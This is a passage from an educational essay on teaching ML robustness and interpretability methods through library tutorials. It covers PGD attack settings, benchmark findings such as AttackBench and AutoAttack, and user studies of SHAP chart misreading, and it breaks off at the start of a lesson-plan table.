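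The limit on the change is usually written ε, and its meaning depends on how the tester measures change. Suppose an attack changes one pixel by 0.03 and another by 0.04, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Measure | What it counts | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any pixel | 0.04 |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the summed squares | 0.05 |
| ℓ1 | The sum of all changes | 0.07 |
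| ℓ0 | The number of pixels changed | 2 |

A report that gives a robust accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.03 is therefore incomplete unless it also names the measure. PyTorch's lesson on adversarial examples has a section on threat models, so students who start there at least see the term.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for an error by changing the image in small steps. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights so that the loss falls. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels so that the loss rises:

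xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its true label, L is the loss and α is the step size. The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel, or 0 where the gradient is zero. Π is the projection, which brings back any pixel that has gone past the limit or outside the valid range.

If a pixel starts at 0.50, with a limit of 0.03, a step of 0.01 and a gradient that keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The fourth step would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The best direction for a pixel can change as the rest of the image changes, so many small steps often find errors that one large step misses. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with a step as large as the limit.

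PGD can miss an error that exists because it only follows the gradient from its starting point. Many implementations can therefore start from a random point within the perturbation limit. They may also restart from several such points and keep any attack that succeeds.

### What the starter examples run

Starter examples in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) train a small model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and most of them attack it with FGSM. The maintainers say they chose the settings to save computing time and did not tune them for accuracy. The XGBoost and LightGBM examples use a black-box method instead, because boosted trees provide no gradients.

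CleverHans' *mnist tutorial* teaches more about testing. It reports accuracy on 10,000 test images without an attack, after a one-step attack, and after PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01. A student can see from one run that the measured accuracy depends on the attack. An option also trains the network on adversarial examples, but it creates them with the same PGD settings as the test. A good score then shows resistance to an attack the network was trained against, and the student would need to test with a different attack to learn more. Captum's one robustness tutorial covers the same two attack methods.

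Foolbox's examples test a model at several perturbation limits. The code in Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* runs PGD at eight limits from 0 to 1. A longer script, Foolbox's *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py*, does something similar with a pretrained network and reports robust accuracy at each limit. With a curve instead of a single number, students can see whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses at the first small change.

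The Torchattacks introduction comes closest to showing how to combine tests. Its example under "Strong attacks" joins FGSM and a 40-step PGD into a single attack. The pairing is weak because FGSM takes only one step and will rarely succeed where 40 steps of PGD have failed, but a student can replace FGSM with an attack less similar to PGD.

### Default settings

A student who runs an attack with its default settings gets a very different test depending on the library. The table gives the defaults for PGD and for Auto-PGD, a later version that adjusts its own step size. The values for Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) come from *art.attacks.evasion*, and those for Torchattacks come from its source code.

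| Attack | Limit | Step size | Steps | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, PGD | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | None |
| ART, Auto-PGD | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 |
| Torchattacks, PGD | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 1 |
| Torchattacks, Auto-PGD | 8/255 | Automatic | 10 | 1 |

ART's default limit on pixel changes is 0.3, almost ten times the Torchattacks default of 8/255. A change of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness levels, which usually leaves a black and white digit readable but badly damages a colour photograph. A well-defended photograph classifier could score close to zero under ART's default and quite well under the Torchattacks default. ART also uses 8/255 in a composite attack for colour images.

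Mismatched units can also make a model look more robust than it is. If a student's images run from 0 to 255 and the limit stays at 0.3, the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3 of a brightness level, and almost any model will look robust. Rescaled images cause a milder version of the problem. Captum's CIFAR notebook rescales pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a limit of 8/255 applied to its inputs allows a change of only 4/255 on the original 0-to-1 scale.

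ART also uses the model's predictions as the labels unless the user passes the true ones. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images before any attack. The attack pushes the network away from its wrong answers on those 100 images, and might push it to the right answer on 30 of them. If the attack also fools the network on 600 of the other 900, the student will measure an accuracy of 33% when the correct figure is at most 30%. Passing the true labels, or counting every image the network misclassified at the start as an error, prevents this overestimate.

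The reference page can also recommend an attack whose default iteration count is low. ART's maintainers describe the Carlini and Wagner ℓ2 attack as among the most effective and advise using it as one of the primary attacks on a new defence. By default, it runs ten iterations in each of ten searches, whereas most implementations use 10,000 steps. The gap is smaller than it looks because ART's version tries several step lengths at each iteration, but a student testing a defence should still raise the iteration count and check whether the attack succeeds on more images.

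These values are unlikely to change often. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists nothing under "Changed". Work on the code continued after the July 2025 release, and OpenTrain's *adversarial robustness toolbox v1 0 0* gives 12 December 2025 as the date of the last recorded update.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Finding an adversarial example for an image proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value but not lower.

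Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 images, another fools it on 600, and at least one of the two fools it on 650.

| Test | Images fooled | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | 400 | 60% |
| Second attack | 600 | 40% |
| Both together | 650 | 35% |

Both attacks succeed on 350 images, so the weaker one found 50 errors that the stronger one missed. The student should report 35% rather than the 50% average, because a real attacker can use whichever method works on each image. A third attack could lower this figure but not raise it.

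The bound holds only if the altered images stay within the limit. A bug that lets pixels change too much would make the model look worse than it is. The bound also applies only to these 1,000 images. As an estimate for new images from the same source, the measured 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. If a certified defence provided such a proof for 200 of the images, the true figure would lie between 20% and 35%.

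Students can use large limits to check the attack itself. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. A measured robust accuracy of 30% at that limit means the attack's search has failed. The eight limits in Foolbox's example include 0.5 and 1.0, so the example already produces the numbers for this check.

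### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of library matters. It tested 102 implementations of about twenty attack methods, taken from six libraries, including the four discussed here, and from the methods' inventors. It ran them against nine networks, five trained on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, and kept the default settings with a few exceptions. To save computing, it ran only 35 of them on ImageNet.

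Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. A forward pass computes the network's output and a backward pass computes the gradient, so an ordinary PGD step uses one of each. Once an attack reached the limit, the benchmark returned a zero gradient and kept the best result so far.

The benchmark scores an attack by how small its successful changes are, compared with the smallest that any of the attacks found. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 2.5. Another attack finds changes of 2, 2, 4 and 4, an average of 3. The largest of the best-known changes is 4, so the second attack's score, called its optimality, is

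(4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.67

or 67%. An attack that matched the best on every image would score 100%. Averaging over several networks gives the overall score. Even 100% would only mean equalling the best attack in the benchmark, because nobody knows the true minimum.

FGSM, the attack in most of ART's starter examples, scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, where the best attack scored 97.6%. Its score was the same in all five libraries that implement it, so for a simple attack it hardly matters which one a student installs. Results differ between libraries for more complicated attacks. The next table compares the original code for Auto-PGD with ART's version on the five CIFAR-10 networks.

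| Measure of change | Original code | ART |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 90.9% | 26% |
| ℓ2 | 92.9% | about 72% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.5% | 77.5% |

The researchers discuss only the ℓ1 result. They inspected the code and found that ART starts the search from five random points by default, while the original starts from one.

Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, so the explanation depends on how the benchmark works. Auto-PGD looks for an error within a fixed limit rather than the smallest change that causes one, so to score it, Cinà and colleagues ran it at up to ten limits, halving the limit after a success and doubling it after a failure until they could narrow down the answer. A budget of 2,000 passes allows 200 for each of ten limits, enough for about 100 steps from one start. Five starts of 100 steps each would use 1,000 passes per limit, and the budget would run out after two limits. Under ℓ1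 the search begins at 10, so it might stop at 5 for an image where a change of 1.3 could have caused an error.

A student who tests at one limit on the size of the change, with no cap on passes, wouldn't have this problem. Five starts would find at least as many errors as the first start alone, using up to five times the computation. With no limit on the size of the change, ART's Auto-PGD fooled the networks on 98.8% of images, so its score of 26% doesn't mean that it misses three quarters of a model's errors. The low score is still a fair warning for anyone who wants to find the smallest change in a limited number of passes.

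The number of starts may not explain the whole gap. The 90.9% figure comes from a later variant of Auto-PGD made for ℓ1, while ART's reference page cites only the 2020 paper that introduced the general method. Rerunning ART's version with `nb_random_init=1` would show how much of the gap is due to the number of starts and how much to the variant. The ART page stored in June 2026 still lists five starts as the default.

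Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, repeat the comparison as a main finding and advise practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it. In their summary, they omit that the gap is for ℓ1, so a reader who saw only this later paper could easily think that ART's attack performs this badly under every measure. They also attribute the 90.9% to a library called AdvLib instead of the original code. The earlier paper's detailed results support attributing it to the original code, since AdvLib's scores on the same five networks average about 81%.

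An attack's original code isn't always better than a library's version. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different losses by default.

In the main CIFAR-10 runs, which processed images in batches of 128, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never searched for an adversarial example. It was still credited with success on 5.2% of images on the undefended network, presumably those the network already got wrong. When run on one image at a time under ℓ∞, the same attack scored 98.5% and tied for first place. The fault could lie in the library or in how the benchmark called it. A student can detect this kind of failure without reading any code by comparing accuracy with and without the attack. If the two are exactly equal, the attack probably did not run.

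### Defences that passed standard tests

Auditing the code isn't enough if a defence happens to block the kind of search that standard attacks use. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) then introduced attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

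Distillation had mostly hidden the gradient. Classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities, and the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the total probability given to the wrong classes. If the right class scores 200 points above every other, that probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which rounds to zero at ordinary precision. PGD steps according to the sign of the gradient, so with a zero gradient it never leaves the original image, and the model appears robust. Carlini and Wagner's attacks worked from the raw scores, which still had a useful gradient.

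In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found the same weakness in much of the next generation of defences. They examined nine defences from one leading conference, and seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or misleading. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. Where a defence included a step with no usable gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step to choose the direction of the search, but checked each result against the real defence.

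By 2020 many researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, but were still missing weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single technique worked on all thirteen, so the team had to study how each defence worked and design an attack for it.

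One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is also among AttackBench's CIFAR-10 networks. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can alter which ones it keeps, and the gradient at one point reveals little about the surrounding area. The table shows how three attacks did under ℓ2. FAB and DeepFool estimate where the nearest boundary between two classes lies and move towards it.

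| Network | Auto-PGD, original | FAB, AdvLib | DeepFool, Foolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.9% | 96.9% | 67.2% |
| Certified defence | 81.1% | 86.1% | 57.6% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 96.6% | 97.4% | 27.1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 92.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.0% | 95.6% | 50.0% |

A student who had tried FAB on the other four networks would have good reason to trust it. On k-winners-take-all, it fooled the network on 98.2% of images, but only with changes so much larger than necessary that it scored close to zero. At any ordinary limit on the size of the changes, the student would conclude that the defence worked. Auto-PGD's 92.8% also needs careful interpretation, because it is relative to the benchmark's other attacks, which are all general-purpose. An attack designed for this defence could find smaller changes than any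 of them.

Random starts help with some of these defences. For example, the loss for a single pixel might be flat within 0.01 of its original value and then rise towards an error at a distance of 0.02. With ART's default PGD settings, the search starts at the original value, finds a zero gradient and never moves. A random start within a limit of 0.03 lands outside the flat part two times in three, and the chance that five random starts all land inside it is 1 in 243. But random starts don't help if a defence flattens the loss across the whole permitted range.

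A black-box attack doesn't need the model's gradient, so it is a useful check on a white-box attack. The black-box attack has less information, so it should normally find fewer errors. If it finds more, the white-box attack has failed and its result is poor evidence of the model's robustness.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to remove the tester's choices. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB and the black-box Square Attack. The developers explain in its introduction (copied at Ecosyste.ms) that they fixed every setting so that nobody has to tune the attacks for a new classifier. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, the same rule that gave the combined 35% for the two tests above.

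One version of Auto-PGD uses a loss designed to avoid the problem with distillation. The loss divides the gap between the raw scores of the true class and its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a hundred leaves this ratio unchanged, so greater confidence alone can't hide the network's gradient. Combining different attacks also helps. On k-winners-take-all, FAB would contribute almost nothing and Auto-PGD would account for most of the successful attacks. Cinà and colleagues likewise conclude that combining attacks can improve a test, since none of their 102 implementations scored 100%.

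RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defences under the same limit. This makes it much harder to publish an impressive figure based on a weak attack. Cinà and colleagues object that a single limit is arbitrary, and the ranking of two models could indeed reverse at a different one. People designing defences can also optimise them against a standard test. AutoAttack's developers recognise that it won't suit every defence, and in September 2021 they added automatic checks for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

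Students can't get a RobustBench result just by calling ART's `AutoAttack` class. By default, it runs ordinary PGD, two versions of Auto-PGD, DeepFool and Square Attack, but not FAB. Its default perturbation limit is 0.3, while the usual RobustBench limit for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ is 8/255. Two reports of "robust accuracy under AutoAttack" could therefore describe quite different tests. Anyone comparing a model with the leaderboard should use the AutoAttack developers' own code and state the version, norm and perturbation limit.

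The toolbox pages teach some of this. Foolbox's example tries several limits, the CleverHans tutorial compares a weak attack with a stronger one, and Torchattacks shows how to combine attacks. But a beginner using these pages is unlikely to see a defence pass a standard test and then fail an adaptive one. ART's list of starter examples describes no such case. A library can't include an adaptive attack as a default, because someone has to read how the defence works and decide what would break it. A student who has learned only to call attacks from a library can expose a weak model, but shouldn't yet be the only person to judge whether a new defence is strong.

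## What people understand after following a tool's tutorial

A student who can run an attack or draw a SHAP chart may still misread the result. The most direct evidence on how often this happens comes from data scientists who used an explanation tool with a short tutorial beside them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven of them work and then surveyed 197.

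### Eleven people and six problems

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They built six common problems into an exercise using 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each of the eleven participants got a notebook with the data, a trained model and one of two explanation tools. Five used SHAP to explain a boosted tree model. The other six used InterpretML's generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its plots show directly how it works.

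Everyone also got a printed tutorial, which the researchers based on the tools' examples and READMEs, the introductory pages that come with the code. It gave a light overview of the mathematics and explained the charts, so it was much like what a newcomer would read on either project's site.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
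| Old data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours were sorted into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A question asked how to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

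Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even with generous scoring that counted any sign of confusion, suspicion, or a wish to test further as a find. Most noticed the old data and the shortage of cases, which a careful person could do without understanding the charts in detail. The other four problems were faults in the data itself, and participants found those in only 11 of 44 possible instances. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

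The false ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the charts. One participant saw it, couldn't explain it, and decided it "makes sense". Another ran separate tests on the data, found that they agreed with SHAP about age, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the tests used the same faulty ages as the model, so their agreement was no evidence that the ages were right.

Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that the developers showed them for a reason. But another SHAP user, who couldn't work out how the library calculated its scores, wanted to go back and check every answer and ended up doubting that the tool was useful at all.

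### The survey of 197

The survey used the same data, models and tools, and again gave everyone access to a tutorial. Participants couldn't run code, so Kaur and colleagues showed them the output of common commands. About half saw the real charts. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared most important.

| What the researchers measured | Real or scrambled charts | GAM or SHAP |
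|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the charts | No difference | Higher with the GAM |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | No difference | Higher with the GAM |
| Mental effort | No difference | Lower with the GAM |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower with scrambled charts | Lower with the GAM, but only for scrambled charts |
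| Willingness to deploy the model | No difference | No difference |
| Suspicions mentioned in written answers | No difference | No difference |

Scrambling had no effect on reading accuracy, which isn't surprising, because those questions covered what the chart showed, not whether it was true. More worryingly, people who saw nonsensical explanations were about as willing to deploy the model as people who saw the real ones, even though they had less confidence in it. About two thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for deployment, although it had been trained on faulty data.

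The GAM's advantage supports choosing a simpler model when it is accurate enough. It doesn't show that Shapley values are harder to understand, because the two tools explained different models and drew different charts. The models were about equally accurate, though, at 90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for the boosted trees.

Kaur and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the charts' axes meant. One axis in each type of chart shows a score, such as a SHAP value. The table combines the answers for both tools.

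| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature's effect | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

Many of those who didn't understand the score thought it was the model's prediction or the correct label. The third group is harder to judge, because someone who wrote "SHAP value" may know nothing more, or may have given a short answer near the end of a 44-minute survey. Even if everyone in this group fully understood the score, about half of the participants got each chart wrong.

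People who were more confident that they understood the charts did tend to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). Those with more machine learning experience also read them more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But one participant with four years' experience saw no problems in a set of scrambled charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

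Every group in both parts of the research had a tutorial, so the results can't show whether the tutorials helped, did nothing or made people overconfident. They do show that a tutorial based on the tools' own documentation wasn't enough for most people to understand the charts. The tutorials already included the details that participants missed, so adding more information to them might not have helped much.

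### What later studies have found

*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis, closely followed this design at ING, a Dutch bank. Ten participants received a short tutorial and used either SHAP or a GAM to examine a model of loan repayment. They found about two of seven problems each, and rated their confidence in understanding the explanations at 4.91 out of 7. This time, nine of the ten noticed the spike caused by the missing values. The participants were also much more cautious, rating their willingness to deploy the model at 2.85 out of 7.

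Their reasons included the model's low accuracy and explanations they didn't clearly understand. People who work in banking may be more used to looking for anomalies, and Baghele also asked them to think aloud, which may have made them more careful. Ten people are too few to show which factor mattered, but the result suggests that poor understanding of a chart doesn't always lead to a poor decision.

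The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), which compared machine learning practitioners with and without explanation tools. Among the 119 participants, those with the tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A chart may provide such an answer before they have looked at the data. The experiment varied only access to the tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a tutorial.

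People who find an explanation clearer may also not understand it any better. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) describes two healthcare studies that compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. In both, people reported understanding a text version of Occlusion-1 better than a SHAP chart (6.55 against 5.62 in the first study, and 6.73 against 6.18 in the second). But there was no evidence that they were better at identifying the correct definition of Occlusion-1 than of SHAP. The definition test combined the text and chart versions of Occlusion-1, so it can't show whether text improved actual understanding.

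Students may now ask an AI assistant to explain a SHAP chart in words, which could produce the same false sense of clarity. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of SHAP output on five tasks about energy forecasts. The explanations raised readers' confidence but didn't improve their accuracy on any task. On the task of estimating how wrong a forecast was, readers were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation.

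The readers in that experiment were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so it is only weak evidence about students. Lukassen and colleagues do cite a similar 2021 result by Jesus and others, in which SHAP and LIME explanations led to lower accuracy than the raw data alone.

### A tutorial that took forty minutes

Some of the same researchers later gave the tutorial itself much more attention. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, developed an explanation method based on weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact favours one hypothesis over its alternative:

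weight of evidence = log [ P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | alternative) ]

If a fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in those without it, its weight of evidence for flu is log 2. A doctor who learns that a patient has a fever adds log 2 to the previous log-odds of flu. Suppose one patient in ten has flu, which is odds of 1 to 9. A fever doubles the odds to 2 to 9, so the probability rises from 10% to about 18%. During an epidemic, the probability of flu given the same fever would be higher, because the starting probability would be higher.

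Ten machine learning practitioners worked through a tutorial notebook on a method for explaining a model's decisions. The notebook contained equations, text, pictures and comprehension questions. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had revised it several times after pilot studies and designed it to take about forty minutes. The participants then used the method to explain how a model had sorted news articles into six categories. Some questions were about why the model had ruled out certain categories, and participants could answer these precisely only by following the explanation step by step.

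Seven of the ten participants answered that second set of questions accurately. People who spent longer on the tutorial, including some with less machine learning experience, tended to give more accurate and thoughtful answers. One participant went back to the tutorial's example to work out how to answer the real questions.

Seven participants still struggled with the starting probabilities, although they spent about a third of their tutorial time on that part, and most ignored or misused them. Two participants gave wrong answers in the main task after confusing a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value.

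These results are more encouraging than those for SHAP, but they don't prove that a longer tutorial works better, because the method, task and questions were all different. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues didn't assign people to spend more or less time, so those who took longer may have been more careful throughout. With only ten participants, the researchers did no statistical tests. The study does show that experienced practitioners will work through a demanding tutorial when someone has set aside the time, though a student reading a library's site alone may not.

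### What TensorFlow users ask about

Questions that people post online give a broader but less direct picture of what tutorials leave unclear. For *One Documentation Does Not Fit All*, Thirimanne, Lemango and colleagues (2025) studied 405 Stack Overflow questions about TensorFlow's documentation. Two researchers read each question and classified what the person was asking and what had caused the problem.

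They traced 64.3% of the questions to inadequate examples, which gave too little information about exceptions and alternatives, and another 28.0% to ambiguous text. In one case, a programmer wanted to switch between two datasets of different shapes, but the official guide only covered datasets of the same shape. The example presumably worked as written and failed only when the programmer needed something slightly different.

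Of the 405 questions, 66.9% were about official tutorials. More people may read tutorials than other documentation, so this figure doesn't show that tutorials are worse. It may also be high because Thirimanne and colleagues found 281 of the questions by searching for words such as "tutorial", "guide" and "official". The other 124 came from a random sample.

Of the 405 questions, about a quarter concerned errors, but only about five concerned interpreting a model's output and one concerned robustness. TensorFlow's tutorials give people reasons to ask about interpretation and robustness, since they include lessons on integrated gradients and the FGSM attack. One possible explanation is that few people read those lessons. Another is that people who misread a chart don't ask for help because, unlike people who get an error, they don't know anything is wrong. The second explanation is plausible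 because many participants in the 2020 survey misunderstood the charts and few mentioned any suspicions.

TensorFlow also divides its tutorials into beginner and advanced levels, and puts integrated gradients and FGSM in the advanced group. Beginner tutorials were somewhat easier to read and had more examples. But the people asking about each level had similar Stack Overflow reputations, so a "beginner" label is a poor guide to who needs help with a page.

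### What education research adds

Research on teaching gives good reason to expect library tutorials to work, at least for some kinds of learning. A notebook that explains each step beside its code resembles a worked example, in which students study a complete solution before solving a similar problem themselves. A 2023 meta-analysis by Barbieri and others combined 55 studies of worked examples in mathematics and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. With that effect, an average student taught with worked examples would score higher than about 68% of students taught without them.

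*Effective Strategies For Teaching Machine Learning* (Moosvi, Fund and colleagues, 2026) cites that research in support of notebooks. The paper pools the methods that six instructors at five North American universities use in introductory courses. The instructors value notebooks because students can change a design choice, run the code and see what happens. However, a mathematics problem usually has an answer that students can check, while a SHAP chart has several defensible versions, so the benefit may be smaller when the hard part is choosing between them.

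Research on software manuals also supports getting started quickly. In the 1980s, John Carroll and colleagues at IBM developed a "minimal manual" for people learning a word processor. It cut most of the explanation, gave learners real tasks straight away and helped them recover from mistakes. People learned the basics faster with it than with the standard manual. But mistakes in a word processor are usually easy to see, because the letter prints badly or the paragraph disappears. A poor choice of background data still produces a tidy chart, so a learner may never notice the mistake.

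Lecturers will most likely want to know whether to begin with the library, with the concept, or by having students write the method from scratch, but neither line of research answers this. Controlled comparisons of these orders are hard to find in machine learning, and there seem to be none for safety methods. A useful study would randomly assign students to begin with either SHAP's notebook or a hand calculation, give both groups the same total time, and test them several weeks later on a new model.

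Students who take a conventional course also make mistakes. Moosvi and colleagues cite a study by Zimmermann, Allin and Zhang in which 93% of student projects in one machine learning course had some error in how they used evaluation data, such as an improper split between training and test sets. It would therefore be unfair to blame documentation for every misunderstanding its readers have.

### Choosing a method before a question

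A lesson that follows an API begins with what the library can do, so students may produce an answer before they know what question they are asking. For example, a student can call `shap.Explainer(model)` without having a hypothesis. One of the eleven participants in the 2020 sessions described the difficulty: "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me".

Published research contains a similar mistake. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, warn that business researchers increasingly use SHAP and LIME output as evidence about relationships in the data, although both methods were designed to explain a model's predictions. In tests on simulated data with known relationships, the explanations often looked reasonable on average but varied widely in how well they recovered the direction and relative importance of the features,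 even when the model predicted accurately. These results do not show that business researchers learned the habit from documentation, and SHAP's site has a detailed warning against drawing causal conclusions.

There is also a good case for starting without a precise question. Nobody in the census exercise would have thought to ask why people aged 38 were so rich until a chart showed the spike. Exploring a model can raise questions that a student couldn't have planned, and a library makes exploring easy. Participants at ING also had a sound idea of what the tools were for. From a list of eleven possible capabilities, the six they chose most often were the six the tools actually had. The danger is that a student will later treat the first chart as the answer instead of using it to decide what to investigate.

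### Assumptions that never cause an error

A student can complete a notebook without learning the assumptions behind a method, because code checks the type and shape of its inputs but usually can't check whether those assumptions hold. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares explanations with p-values, which universities teach people to interpret because calculating them isn't enough. The paper argues that SHAP and gradient methods are at least as complex as p-values and require data science training, but that people can understand counterfactual explanations without specialist knowledge.

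Experienced practitioners' difficulty with starting probabilities fits this argument. So do the survey answers about chart axes, since a person who mistakes a SHAP value for a prediction can't sensibly ask what was averaged to produce it.

One defense of tutorials is that people use many methods well without being able to explain them. In the weight-of-evidence study, participants who struggled with starting probabilities still correctly answered questions that depended on them. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that these participants may have picked up the information from the probabilities on the screen. This defense is strong when the tool displays what the user needs, but weaker for SHAP, whose waterfall chart doesn't show which background rows the library used or whether it combined features in impossible ways.

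### When not to use a method

Tutorial writers choose examples in which the method works, so students may not learn when to avoid it. SHAP's summary bar chart is one example. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) points out that methods for explaining individual predictions weren't designed to describe a whole model. SHAP and InterpretML still offer a "makeshift" overall ranking, which averages the size of each feature's scores across all the data and ignores their signs.

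That average can hide large effects on a few people, which a safety reviewer needs to see. Suppose a model scores 100 patients. One feature raises the score by 0.5 for half of them and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest. A second feature raises the score by 5 for five patients, lowers it by 5 for another five, and doesn't change it for the other ninety. Both features have an average effect size of 0.5, so their bars are the same length. A plot with one point per patient would show the difference.

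The TensorFlow questions suggest that missing exceptions are a common problem in documentation beyond SHAP's. But a page that listed every exception would be long, and research on minimal manuals suggests that beginners do better when they can start work quickly. Beginners can also recognise some limits for themselves. Eight of the eleven participants in the 2020 sessions realised that twenty misclassified cases weren't enough to guide improvements to the model, even though the exercise required them to try. Participants had more trouble when a chart looked complete and the question gave no hint of a problem.

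Some tutorials show a method failing, as Captum's Llama 2 tutorial does with feature ablation. A tutorial organized around an API can therefore also teach a method's limits, if its writer includes an example to show them.

### Moving to another tool

A student who has learned one library's calls may not recognise the same idea in another library, or notice when two similar calls do different things. The programmer who couldn't adapt TensorFlow's dataset example had trouble even within a single library. According to Nam, Myers and colleagues (2023), developers learning a new API often can't find what they need in its documentation and turn to sites such as Stack Overflow instead. Nam and colleagues built a tool that adds comparisons of similar TensorFlow functions to the documentation, using 198 facts from Stack Overflow answers. The need for such a tool suggests that reference pages tend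 to describe each function separately, leaving readers to work out which to use.

Learning the theory first doesn't solve this problem by itself. A student who can derive the Shapley formula still won't know the default settings of `KernelExplainer`, or how they differ from a similar R package's. Experience running one method can also carry over to another when both are called the same way, as in Captum.

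None of the studies of SHAP users tested whether they could apply what they learned to another explanation tool. The weight-of-evidence study came closest. Its participants applied what they learned from a tutorial's medical example to a model of news articles, but they used the same tool throughout. Students taught through one library may transfer their knowledge well to others, or they may mainly remember the names of its functions.

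### Whether working code leads people to the theory

The most attractive argument for library-first teaching is that a working result makes students want to know how it was produced. Experienced teachers already do something similar: almost all of the six instructors in the 2026 paper introduce mathematics just before students need it instead of all at the start, and one does so specifically to help students see why it is necessary. They also return to basic ideas later in the course, in more depth each time. A SHAP notebook could be the first encounter with an idea, with the formula following once students have a chart they want to explain.

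That argument depends on the second encounter happening. In a course, the lecturer can schedule it, but someone learning alone has to choose to go back. Theory would have helped the participant who lost faith in SHAP, whose whole difficulty was not knowing how the library calculated its scores. That person became curious, questioned the tool, and then stopped relying on it. Most of the others felt they already understood the charts, so they had little reason to read further. Nobody seems to have followed people from their first library tutorial to find out how many later study the theory.

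## How to build a lesson on a library tutorial

A lecturer can design the lesson so that students have to use the theory after making their first working chart, rather than leaving them to return to it on their own. The seven steps below fit around most library tutorials. People learning alone can follow them too, but they need someone else to prepare the faulty model if they want to test whether they can find the fault.

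| Step | Rough time | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question the method should answer | 10 minutes | No possible result would change the student's mind |
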